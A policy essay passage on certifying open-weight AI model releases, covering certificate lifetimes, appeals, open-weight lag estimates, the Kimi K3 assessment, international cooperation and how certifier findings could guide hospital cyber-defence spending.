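Suppose serious new flaws in hospital software appear at random, one every 60 days on average. The chance that none appears is 61% over 30 days but 22% over 90 days. A three-month certificate would therefore probably be out of date before it expired. The certificate should lapse after perhaps 30 days, or sooner if a new flaw or a better attack method undermines it. Vaccine factories change more slowly, so findings about them could stay valid for longer.

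### Who hears appeals?

Developers will want to challenge refusals. In the five-body example, suppose all five must still approve, but the developer can take any refusal to a second team. This team also errs 10% of the time, independently of the first. If every field is ready, the chance of wrongful withholding falls from 41% to 5%. But if one field is unready, the chance of wrongful certification rises from 7% to 18%, because the developer has two chances to get a mistaken approval.

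Hospitals, patients and others at risk should therefore be able to appeal against approvals too. They would have to appeal before the weights go online, so an approval should take effect only after a waiting period. FEMA allows 30 days for appeals against its approval of a reactor's emergency plans, but open-weight releases may need a shorter period.

Courts are well suited to deciding whether the certifier followed the law and treated developers equally, but less suited to deciding whether it should have forecast six hospital outages instead of four. A technical tribunal with access to the secret evidence could rehear factual disputes, and a court could review the tribunal's procedure. Both would need deadlines, because withholding the model might no longer be useful by the end of a six-month hearing.

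### How much time can a refusal buy?

Suppose defences need T months, and an equivalent open-weight model will appear elsewhere in L months. Withholding a model then helps for at most the shorter of the two periods, because after T months the defences are ready and after L months attackers can use the other model.

The usual way to estimate L is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This is a reasonable guide when the developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is ahead of everyone else's.

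| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

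The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model can be close to the best at general tasks but further behind at hacking. Epoch AI finds a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, though it took the two measurements several months apart. AISI's range reflects two kinds of hacking test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each need one skill, and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

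The measured lag also depends on the choice of test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch AI's hacking figures rest on little evidence. Epoch AI also published its hacking estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were out, so the current lag could be shorter.

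Suppose hospitals need 12 months to fix their backups. If L is three months, as Raschka's figure suggests, withholding the model gives them three months and leaves them exposed for the other nine. If L is six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, they are exposed for five and a half. If they needed only two months, withholding would give them enough time on either estimate, and the certifier could ignore the disagreement.

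Nobody should assume that the hacking lag applies to biology. AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

The lags are also a poor guide to L when the applicant is behind other open-weight models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Ergo trailed closed models by 175 days, but it scored 323 on Raschka's chosen index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, scored 337. By that measure L was zero, and refusing Ergo a certificate would have gained no time. To justify a refusal, the certifier would have needed evidence that Ergo was better than Kimi at something dangerous.

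Defenders could gain time if companies warned them before releasing a model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score with private models before releasing them. Hospitals warned when a company first saw a dangerous ability in testing could begin their 12 months of work before the public lag started.

### Kimi K3 and the limit of a national certificate

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. They found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when that model came out in June.

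The two institutes did much of what a certifier would need from them. They tested a foreign model before its weights were due for release and published the result in time for defenders to read it. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and neither institute had any authority over the company.

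If Britain or the United States had refused K3 a certificate, Moonshot could still have published the weights from China. Export controls could have restricted what Americans did with them, but a criminal elsewhere could have downloaded a copy. Foreign developers sometimes wait voluntarily, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but a certifier can't plan a country's defences on the assumption that the next company will too.

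K3 also shows that refusing a domestic release can achieve little. Imagine that an American developer had applied in mid-June to publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. Even if the certifier had refused and had somehow kept GLM-5.2 offline too, K3's planned release would have ended the benefit about six weeks later.

### Could countries assess models together?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too. That is plausible, since a pandemic would cross borders, but a shared interest does not ensure that either government will trust the other's tests.

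Evaluation institutes already cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). According to the UK AI Security Institute, its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, where the strongest open-weight models come from, is not a member. Members have run joint tests, but the AI Security Institute's list of participants in the third, which was on AI agents, does not include the United States. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance on testing models, so it could help with a shared capability report but not with a finding about hospitals.

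China and the United States have begun their own talks. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a speech before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that President Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails. An incident channel could warn a country that somebody was misusing a model, but by then the weights might already be public.

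Both countries also signed a statement with 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in July. It backs open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The phrase is general enough that each government can decide what counts as strong.

Countries could share judgments about a model's capabilities fairly easily, because a downloaded model is the same everywhere. Each country's institute could test its own developers' models by an agreed method, with foreign observers, so that no company would have to send unreleased weights abroad. Judgments about readiness are harder to share, because defences differ from country to country and governments will not want to reveal to rivals which of their hospitals are most poorly defended.

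Requiring every country to approve would also repeat the problem with the five bodies on a larger scale. If each of the network's ten members could veto a release and each independently made a wrongful refusal 10% of the time, the group would wrongly block a release 65% of the time. One shared capability report would reduce the number of separate judgments, but a mistake in it would mislead every country. Two competing reports, perhaps one American and one Chinese, would be slower but safer.

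A more modest agreement might only require each government to make its developers announce capable open-weight releases, say, 60 days in advance and share the test results. No country would have to accept a foreign veto, and defenders everywhere would have some time to prepare.

### Is a certificate still useful if it can't stop the model?

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their reasoning to be that powerful hacking tools can no longer be kept from malicious users, and he agrees. On this view it matters little whether a certifier can block a particular model, but a government could still use the certifier's findings to decide where to spend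 money.

For example, the hypothetical hospitals suffered 126 long outages in the first year. Improving recovery alone, so that only a fifth of victims were slow to recover, would have reduced the figure to 28. Patching all but 5% of hospitals without improving recovery would have reduced it to nine. A government that could afford only one measure should therefore have paid for patches, but it would have needed both to get below the limit of five.

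These findings would be just as useful if the model came from abroad. A certifier could publish a judgment on whether hospitals could withstand any model as capable as Kimi K3, whoever released it. It could also start its assessment as soon as a closed model showed that level of capability, without waiting for a developer to apply.

Some people argue that organisations improve their defences only after a dangerous model is public, so withholding it would only delay that work. Even if they are right, the government would need to know which organisations to help first.

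A government could get this information without a certifier by paying for regular exercises and surveys. A formal certificate adds a fixed standard and a signature, which make a bad result harder for a minister to ignore. But when the signature can't affect a release, the signatory risks less by being wrong, and hospitals may learn to ignore refusals after a new foreign model makes one irrelevant. The certifier should therefore say what each refusal is meant to achieve, such as keeping the weights private for three months while hospitals install a patch, so that people can check afterwards whether it worked. If others can already download a model, the certifier should refuse to call society ready and publish the repairs it needs, but shouldn't claim that keeping another copy private will protect anyone.
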